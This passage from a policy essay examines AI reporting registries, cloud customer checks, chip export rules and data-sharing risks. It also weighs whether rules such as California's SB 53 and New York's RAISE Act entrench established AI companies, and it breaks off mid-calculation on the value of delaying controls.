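The Commerce Department began collecting such information under President Biden's 2023 executive order. On 26 January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing powerful models, or planning to. In September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would make the reports routine.

The rule would have covered any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any tightly networked cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster in the example is exactly at the cluster threshold, so one more chip would have made it reportable. A training run using it at 40% utilisation would pass 10²⁶ operations after 29 days. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

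Each of them would have sent a notice every quarter listing what it planned to do in the next six months. The department would then have asked questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. They had to cover:

- training activities, and the physical and digital security around them
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous
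- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

Almost none of this information concerns people who use AI, so the danger to personal privacy was small. The commercial danger was much greater. A notice due on 15 April would have listed a company's plans up to 15 October, which are more useful to a competitor than an estimate of a finished model's size. A thief could have learned from the security answers who held the model weights and how they were protected. The department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it, but proposed that companies send the quarterly notices by email in the meantime.

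For these reports, the department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which bars officials from disclosing confidential business information collected under it. A wilful breach can bring a year in prison. But the ban doesn't apply if the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. The law would therefore restrain an official who wanted to leak a report to a rival company, but not a president who wanted a favoured contractor to see a competitor's test results.

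The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, which gives it a commercial interest in the industry and makes favouritism easier to imagine. A full chip registry would show the government who was buying from Intel's competitors. There is no public evidence that officials have used confidential reports to help Intel.

The September proposal never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. Nobody has documented a leak from the January survey or a case of officials using the answers against a company. This is weak evidence that such reporting is safe, because it comes from one survey of a handful of companies, and a company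 might never learn that a rival had seen its answers.

The EU imposes a lighter duty. Since August 2025, developers whose general-purpose models meet the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks. This scheme is also new, and there are no known cases of its abuse.

### Checking who rents computing power

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a much wider scheme for cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), to report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large model useful for cyberattacks.

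The records would have included names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses customers logged in from, with dates and times. Because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too, the duty would have affected many people the government had no wish to identify.

Several groups objected to how many services the proposed rule covered. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, lawyers at Fenwick, pointed out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition included proxy services, domain-name services and content delivery networks. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, thought the rule could apply to virtually any online service that lets users enter information. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers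 at Risk* (2024), the Consumer Choice Center called the scheme a threat to free speech online. This is a reasonable worry for anyone who runs an anonymous website, because the company hosting it would need to know who they were.

Other comments questioned whether the checks would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said they depended on attackers telling the truth about themselves. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft wanted the department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". The proposal did allow a provider with a good programme for deterring abuse to win an exemption from the identity checks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) saw potential in this, provided the department set out the minimum contents of a programme and gave companies due process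 before revoking an exemption.

If the Chamber is right, criminals would have given false details and the scheme would have collected accurate data only on honest customers. But the Chamber's objection is stronger for ordinary servers than for AI training. A hacker can rent a small server for a few dollars under an invented name. Somebody who rents 10,000 AI chips for 90 days at, say, $2 per chip-hour owes about $43 million, and few providers would extend that much credit to a stranger. Limiting identity checks to very large customers would therefore keep most of their value for AI policy and spare nearly everyone else.

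The 2024 proposal has not become law, but the department has since adopted a rule closer to this narrower kind. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, earlier official opinions, starting in 2009, had held that selling remote computing power was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not import.

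Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. If the chip in the earlier example reaches its top speed on 16-bit numbers, it scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. The September 2024 proposal would not have covered any cluster of fewer than 100,000 such chips.

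To comply with the rule, data centres must find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This information is about companies, so the rule endangers individuals much less than the 2024 proposal did. However, its licence exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, may push data centres to look more closely at their customers' work. To use the exemption, a data centre needs some way of knowing what its customer is running.

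The department put the rule into force before taking public comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence. Customer checks were already part of export policy. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), they have been among the conditions for case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 since 15 January 2026.

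### China's algorithm registry and the EU's database

China has the longest experience with a compulsory register. Since March 2022 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A filing gives the provider's name, the type of algorithm, where the company uses it and a self-assessment of its security. The regulator published its first list that August, with entries from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In a study that year, Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that companies had to tell the regulator a good deal about their training data and possible risks, while the public saw only short, general descriptions.

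Controlling content was an aim of the rules from the start. They direct providers to promote mainstream values and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for material that reflects well on the country and its leadership. In 2023 the government extended the filing duty to public chatbots and similar services, which must also pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models themselves, asking many questions about political topics and President Xi Jinping.

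China's algorithm register is the clearest case of a government using an AI register to control what people can read. Officials announced that purpose, so it is not function creep. The case does not show how much difference the register made, because the government censored the internet long before 2022 and could have ordered ByteDance to change an algorithm without a form on file. The register gives officials a list of companies to order and some idea of what to ask for. The same rules also gave users a right to switch off personalised recommendations and required delivery platforms to protect their drivers' interests when setting routes and pay. Sheehan and Du studied what companies had to disclose. No published research has shown officials using the filings to track individual users or to pass one company's methods to another, though outsiders would have little chance of discovering either.

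The EU's database is meant mainly to inform the public. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, must register them before putting them on the market. Each entry will name the provider, explain the system's purpose, and briefly describe its inputs and logic. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. Someone denied a benefit by an algorithm could then find out that the algorithm exists, so this kind of register can help check surveillance, even though it could also be a source of it.

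The public part of the database, however, leaves out entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control. These go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. There are good reasons not to tell criminals how the police look for them, but it means the public will learn least about the systems most likely to be used to watch people.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

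No AI registry in a democracy has lasted long enough to test the claim of function creep, so critics rely on other government records. Their best recent example is the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). People have to give it accurate personal details and are legally guaranteed confidentiality in return. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax information under President Nixon, Congress barred the IRS from sharing the data except under strict conditions (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

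In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people living in the country illegally. ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people and received 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The law allows such disclosures only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation or proceeding. The government told a judge that one ICE employee had received all the responses.

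The law also requires the agency making a request to supply the taxpayer's address, which helps to show that the agency already knows who it is looking for. The IRS procedure checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number. Thomson Reuters reported that, as the district court noted, ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received a real address. The IRS admitted in February 2026 that ICE had supplied incomplete addresses for some of the people whose details the IRS disclosed. It put the figure at under 5% of them, or fewer than about 2,400 people.

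The courts stopped part of this data sharing. On 21 November 2025 a federal judge in Washington barred further disclosures that did not strictly comply with the law. Her ruling, *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), found that the IRS had abandoned a policy of strict confidentiality without acknowledging or explaining the change. The appeals court in Washington upheld her order on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure processed millions of records "without any individual review". In a separate case in February 2026, a judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE not to use the information it had already received. The government's appeal of that order was still pending in mid-September.

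But in February the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2026), had refused to block the agreement itself. In that separate lawsuit, immigrant groups argued that the law did not allow the IRS to release addresses alone. The judges found that it did, if the right official made a complete request for a permitted purpose. They gave little weight to the IRS's earlier, stricter reading of the law.

The case supports the critics. Officials took data that people had supplied for tax purposes and used it for immigration enforcement without a new law, and the courts acted only after the agency had disclosed tens of thousands of addresses. The case also shows how exceptions can weaken a limit on the use of data. Congress had allowed disclosure for criminal investigations, and in 2025 officials used that exception on a scale for which the procedure lacked adequate checks. A law on AI registries that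 allowed other uses "for national security" would leave officials even more room.

How far this example applies to AI registries depends on the data they hold. ICE wanted tax records because they contain the home addresses of much of the population. A list of 15 AI developers or a registry of data-centre chips would be useless for finding migrants. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers is much closer to the tax records, because it would have linked many people's real names and payment details to what they did online.

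### The personnel office breach

A government can also lose its records to thieves. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. Applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and treatment for mental illness. The intruders also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who cannot change them. American officials blamed China. The office's inspector general had warned the year before that some of its systems were running without a valid security authorisation.

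The government collected these files to keep spies out of sensitive jobs. A foreign intelligence service that obtained them could use them to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. An AI registry could likewise end up helping the people it was meant to guard against.

The number of people affected would be far smaller, though. The personnel office kept millions of files on connected systems because staff across the government needed them. Detailed reports from 15 developers would fit on one offline computer in a room that only a few officials could enter. That would be inconvenient but fairly cheap, and would remove the most obvious route for an intruder. A registry that tracked every sale and transfer of chips would be harder to isolate, because sellers would need to update it constantly.

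### Collecting less and revealing less

Supporters of reporting usually respond to concerns about surveillance and commercial secrecy by proposing to cover only very large users. This works well against surveillance, since students and newspapers don't own 100,000 AI chips, but it does little to protect commercial secrets, because the companies still required to report have the most valuable ones.

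Publishing only the national total of AI chips has a similar weakness, because when few companies own them, each can subtract the holdings it knows about to learn about the rest. Suppose three companies own 500,000 chips between them. If one has 200,000 and has read in a press release that another has 180,000, it can work out that the third has 120,000. Statistical agencies often withhold totals based on too few respondents for this reason, and an AI regulator might have to do the same. Publishing only totals also doesn't protect the individual reports that the regulator holds.

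In January 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a former IRS contractor, to five years in prison for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans. Such a sentence should deter other contractors, but an official who shares data on a superior's orders, with government lawyers defending the practice, has less reason to fear punishment. The appeals court tried to change that in September by warning that government staff faced "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). The court had also upheld a requirement that the IRS give advance notice of further disclosures, because unlawful ones would be hard or impossible to remedy. An AI registry could similarly be required to notify an independent judge or inspector of each proposed new use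 of its data before that use began.

Giving officials less information would leave them less to misuse. If chips certified only that a training run had stayed below a threshold, as the FlexHEG design would allow, the rival in the earlier example would have no chip count to multiply. O'Gara and colleagues add that such hardware could let outside auditors test a model without direct access to its weights, but the hardware is still unproven.

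A simpler technique is available now. A company could write a full record of a training run, add a long random number, and send the regulator only a short code computed from the two. The code reveals nothing about the record. If investigators later had grounds to demand the record, they could recompute the code to check whether the company had changed anything. Without the random number, a rival who obtained the code could try plausible records until one matched, because chip counts are easy to guess. This method keeps the details from the government until it has a reason to ask for them, but it cannot show that the original record was true.

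## Whether the rules protect established AI companies from competition

Rules entrench established companies, or incumbents, when they make it harder for newcomers to win customers. A reporting duty can affect competition even if no report leaks to a rival, because complying costs money that a large company can spare more easily than a small one. Critics of AI regulation often also say that the leading companies want this outcome and lobby for it. That claim needs separate evidence, because a badly designed law could shut out newcomers even if every incumbent had opposed it.

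### Heavy rules and weak rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to each protected company, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes Stigler, argues that AI regulation is especially likely to favour the industry because regulators know much less than the companies about a fast-changing technology.

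The economist Bruce Yandle explained how rules that protect established companies from competition win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large AI developers to the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that some companies may share their concerns.

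The theory that large AI companies support safety rules to keep out competitors is hard to refute, because any safety rule they support will fit it. A better test is whether the rule costs newcomers more than incumbents, and whether a cheaper rule would protect the public equally well.

Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition covers burdensome rules that keep out new companies, as in Stigler's model, and weak rules that spare incumbents the cost of protecting the public. It does not cover lobbying that fails or leads to a good law.

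Rules that are too heavy and rules that are too weak need opposite remedies. Lawmakers should narrow a licence that is keeping out start-ups, but restore an audit that the public needs if lobbyists have removed it. Weak rules also do not necessarily entrench anyone, since newcomers may have the same freedom as incumbents while the public bears the risk.

Ball points out that industries outside AI might capture a central AI regulator too. AI could threaten the incomes of lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies. A rule that only law firms may sell contracts drafted by AI would protect them from both OpenAI and start-ups.

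### What a fixed cost does

Suppose a law requires each AI developer to spend $2 million a year on compliance, enough to pay five specialists $400,000 each. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that brings in $10 million, which might well have to close.

If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing, and a company exactly at the threshold pays 0.4% of its revenue. That is still 20 times the share that the $10 billion company pays, but the difference is unlikely to determine which of them survives.

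Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated how much American employers spent on complying with regulation between 2002 and 2014, using records of workers' occupations and descriptions of the tasks in each job. On average, compliance took 1.34% of a firm's wage bill. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at both smaller and larger ones. One likely reason is that many American rules exempt small employers, while the largest can spread the cost over more staff.

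If AI rules follow this pattern, they will most burden companies that have outgrown the exemption but not yet caught up with the leaders, and these companies may be the most likely to challenge the leaders. However, the study measures only the labour costs of existing businesses, so it misses companies that never started because of a rule.

Published cost estimates for AI rules mostly cover the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that the required quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. For a company with €1 million in annual revenue, the set-up cost alone would be 19% to 33% of one year's revenue. The concern that rules protect established companies is therefore better founded for these requirements than for laws aimed at the largest models.

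### The lines that lawmakers drew

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for the largest general-purpose models all use compute thresholds, but only the two American laws add a revenue test.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations |
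| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims. A company with revenue of $500 million or less that trains a model above the compute threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short document with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review the plan every year, and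 summarise its risk assessments for the state.

Because the exemption is based on revenue, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing counts as small, even though it could afford to comply. The exemption therefore favours well-funded newcomers over incumbents and somewhat reduces safety. Revenue from affiliates counts towards the threshold, so a company like Google cannot qualify for the exemption by placing its models in a small subsidiary.

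New York imposes nearly the same duties, but large developers must also pay a share of the costs of the new state office that oversees them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the office cost $10 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Dividing the bill in proportion to revenue would make these percentages equal.

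The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's (DLA Piper, 2025), and low revenue does not exempt a company above it from the extra duties. The EU law is therefore the most likely of the three to burden a small developer of large models.

### How much the chips cost

The cost of compute would keep most companies out of this market even if there were no rules. At 40% of its top speed, the chip from the registry example would need about 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations:

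10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $139 million, and a compliance duty that costs $2 million adds 1.4%. A run at the EU's threshold costs about $14 million, so the same duty adds 14%. Both percentages overstate the burden, because a developer also pays for staff, failed experiments and the chips it uses to serve customers.

An economist made the same point in an early 2024 interview with Wei and colleagues, saying that regulatory barriers to entry do not apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Five companies came to own most of the world's AI compute mainly because they could afford it. The R Street Institute itself says that models that need vast amounts of data and thousands of chips favour a handful of firms.

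However, high costs have not given any company a secure lead. The think tank's account of regulatory capture cites research finding that the lead passed back and forth among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 80% from 2023. The think tank sees this competition as the reason incumbents might want protection. That motive is plausible, but the same figures suggest that the rules adopted so far have not protected incumbents much.

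This comparison will change as computing gets cheaper. If the price of compute halved every two years, the $139 million run would cost about $17 million after six years, and compliance would add about 12% to that. A revenue exemption would still protect small companies from the heaviest duties, but a law with only a compute threshold would cover more of them each year.

Lawmakers could also help newcomers directly. California's SB 53, for example, creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If the state builds it at a useful size, it could help competition more than reducing start-ups' paperwork would.

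### What Europe's data protection law did to competition

AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their market effects well, so critics often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing in May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which outside suppliers each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

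One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and the supplier market was 17% more concentrated. Sites had tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those belonging to Google and Facebook. By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared overall. But advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated than before.

Johnson and colleagues trusted the first-week figures more than the later ones because they lacked a clean comparison group for the rest of the year. The rebound is also hard to interpret. Regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to small suppliers because they stopped expecting punishment. Stricter enforcement might have kept the market concentrated for longer.

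A more alarming study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law had driven out about a third of the available apps and that new apps were arriving at half the previous rate. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

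A 2022 reply from the University of Oxford gives good reasons to doubt the first figure. Google was removing outdated and poor-quality apps from its store at the time, and more than 116,000 disappeared on a single day about two months before GDPR enforcement began. Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and ruled them out because of their timing, but according to the Oxford reply, they missed this purge. Google had also tightened its review of new apps, which might explain part of the fall in their number.

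The direct costs of the GDPR are a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, because the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, while SB 53 applies to only a handful of AI developers. The behaviour of business customers may be a better guide. Websites in 2018 had reason to see a large supplier as legally safer, and a hospital choosing an AI system might likewise prefer one whose developer publishes a formal safety plan. Even if the law exempted a smaller competitor from writing a plan, the hospital could still ask for one. This is conjecture in the case of AI, but it is a better objection to relying on exemptions than the number of apps that disappeared after the GDPR.

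### What experts and news reports say about capture

The 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024 lend little support to Stigler's version of capture. They spoke to policy experts in government, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts named setting the policy agenda as an important way companies exert influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine.

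Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, and most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed the use of policy to affect competition. One of them thought that AI companies were not yet trying to build barriers to entry because they had not turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer holds.

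A former congressional staffer suggested a milder form of exclusion, in which large companies ask lawmakers to make their existing practices compulsory. The large companies avoid new costs, while their competitors have to catch up. SB 53 partly fits this description because, according to its preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. But safety laws commonly make good practice compulsory, and SB 53 exempts smaller competitors from its main duty.

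Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for regulatory capture in news reports. They sorted the methods companies use into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to recruiting small firms to oppose a rule, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The two most common justifications, that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15), are both arguments for weaker rules.

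These counts are weak evidence of how common each mechanism is. Members of the team had shared 25 of the articles among themselves, and the other 75 came from a sample of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles and 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about whether any mechanism changed a law. They also do not list seeking stricter rules to exclude rivals as a separate mechanism, so their results cannot show that it is rare.

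Incumbents can also dominate private standards bodies, which don't have to hold public hearings or answer to voters. One of the 27 capture mechanisms listed is a consortium that sets standards without involving other affected groups. This is a problem for the R Street Institute's proposal to rely on private governance, including voluntary standards bodies and insurers. The think tank proposes this partly because competition between them should make capture harder.

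### What the companies have asked for

The best evidence that incumbents wanted heavy rules is Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Licensing is the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler's theory predicts incumbents will seek. But Altman also told the senators that he did not want to slow small start-ups or open-source projects. Around the same time, OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels to keep general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category, which would have reduced its own duties.

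Since then most large developers have opposed new duties or tried to lighten them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for models costing more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, but the enacted text does not.

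An amendment in March 2026 also cut the maximum penalties under New York's law by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer's first violation can now cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and any later one $3 million instead of $30 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum would be $300 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original law applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The final version replaced that test with California's definitions.

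These changes look more like capture through weak rules than through heavy ones, but a law can be made lighter for other reasons. Governor Kathy Hochul said that New York's original bill lacked specificity, and matching California's definitions spares companies the cost of following two different laws. To establish capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, a critic would have to show that the changes left the public worse off and that company influence caused them.

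The push for federal pre-emption, meaning national rules that override state ones, raises the same difficulty. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December to set up a task force to challenge state laws, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

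Small companies benefit from uniform rules. If ten states each imposed a different requirement that cost $2 million to meet, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance. This argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are nearly identical and impose almost nothing on small companies. It is stronger against laws that regulate the many businesses using AI to make decisions, as Colorado's did.

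Congress has not yet passed a pre-emption statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan called for a version that would let states keep stricter laws. That version would protect the public from a weak national rule but give up much of the uniformity that companies want.

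### Political money and the accusation against Anthropic

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that political groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The larger of two rival networks, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

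Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that more than $21 million was spent on a single Democratic primary in New York. The Leading the Future network opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and the Public First network supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost. Spending on this scale can make lawmakers cautious even when the candidates it supports lose, but so far it has not gotten either side the law it wants.

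The spending does not fit a simple version of Stigler's theory. OpenAI's president is funding the campaign against heavy rules, together with investors who own stakes in many start-ups. If such rules reliably protected incumbents, he would have good reason to fund the campaign for them instead.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that it had supported the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

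Anthropic does have something to gain. It published a safety plan before California required one, so the law probably cost it little, and a company close to regulators can influence stricter rules later. But SB 53 would be a poor way to exclude competitors. Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can all afford to comply, and the companies it might want to keep out are largely exempt. The accusation would be more convincing if Anthropic were asking for a licensing requirement that also applied to start-ups.

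### Open-weight developers

Open-weight models put more pressure on established companies' prices than almost anything else, because customers can run them without paying the developer. The R Street Institute cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as evidence that newcomers can still challenge the leaders. A rule that made open-weight releases impossible would protect established companies far more than any reporting duty would.

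Some rules could protect established AI companies from open-weight competitors without mentioning open weights. A duty to monitor every user or to switch off a dangerous model would be expensive for OpenAI, but an open-weight developer could not comply, whatever its revenue, because it has no control over other people's copies of its model.

SB 53 mostly avoids this problem. Its security provision covers only unreleased weights, so a company can publish a model without breaching it. Developers must report an incident only after they discover it, and an open-weight developer may never do so. A start-up that adapts somebody else's large model also appears to fall outside the law, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power the company itself used or intends to use.

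Exempting all open-weight models, whatever their size, would spare rich companies as well as small laboratories. Meta, one of the world's richest companies, would have been exempt for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model it trained in 2024 with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, according to an expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, companies tried to widen the open-source exemption and raise the compute thresholds. The French start-up Mistral employed Cédric O, a former government official, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Mistral was a newcomer competing with much larger American companies, so the exemption might have increased competition while weakening protection for the public.

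The EU's compromise excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless they are among the largest. This is reasonable if the largest models carry risks that a developer can reduce only before release. A ban on publishing them would need much better evidence, because established companies would gain from it even if the officials supporting it cared only about safety.

### Controls that cannot exempt small companies

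Exemptions work less well for controls built into chips. If a location check covered only chips from large manufacturers, smugglers would buy from the small ones, so a regulator would want every comparable chip to have the check. Suppose developing and certifying protected hardware costs $50 million. That would be about 0.04% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, which was about $130 billion, but 50% of revenue for a chip start-up that brings in $100 million.

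Nvidia has nonetheless argued publicly against built-in controls, which suggests that it expects to lose more from foreign customers' distrust than it would gain from weaker competitors. It could still benefit from a mandate if auditors came to treat its Fleet Intelligence software as the standard, because every rival would then have to build an equivalent.

A government could reduce this advantage by paying for a shared, open design that any manufacturer could use, which would spread the $50 million over all taxpayers. It could also accept site audits instead from companies whose chips lack the function, so that a small manufacturer could sell its chips while it caught up. But site audits cost money too, and a start-up with customers in 20 countries might find them as hard to afford as the hardware.

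## Rules fixed before the risks are understood

A control on AI can do harm even if nobody abuses it and no company profits from it, because its designers misjudged the technology. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such misjudgements are hard to avoid. While a technology is new, a government can steer it cheaply but can't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, factories and livelihoods depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

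Supporters of early controls expect AI to be too entrenched to control if governments wait, while critics stress that nobody knows yet which controls AI will need. These concerns are the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma, which also applies to a control function built into millions of chips. Its designers can change it easily before the chips go on sale, when they have no experience of its use, but changing it afterwards is difficult. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct.

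Lock-in is premature when a rule or system becomes hard to change before anyone has the evidence to judge it. A rule can be badly wrong without being locked in. Suppose an agency sets a reporting threshold ten times too low. If it can correct the threshold the next month, some companies will have filled in unnecessary forms. But if chipmakers have built the threshold into a circuit, correcting it may mean waiting for the chips to wear out. A rule that was right at first can also become wrong as AI changes.

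### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a control would operate for ten years. There is a 60% chance that it does more good than harm, worth +10 a year on some scale, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 a year. The government can install it now, or it can wait a year, learn which case holds, and install it only if it is good. If nobody can ever remove the control, installing it now is worth:

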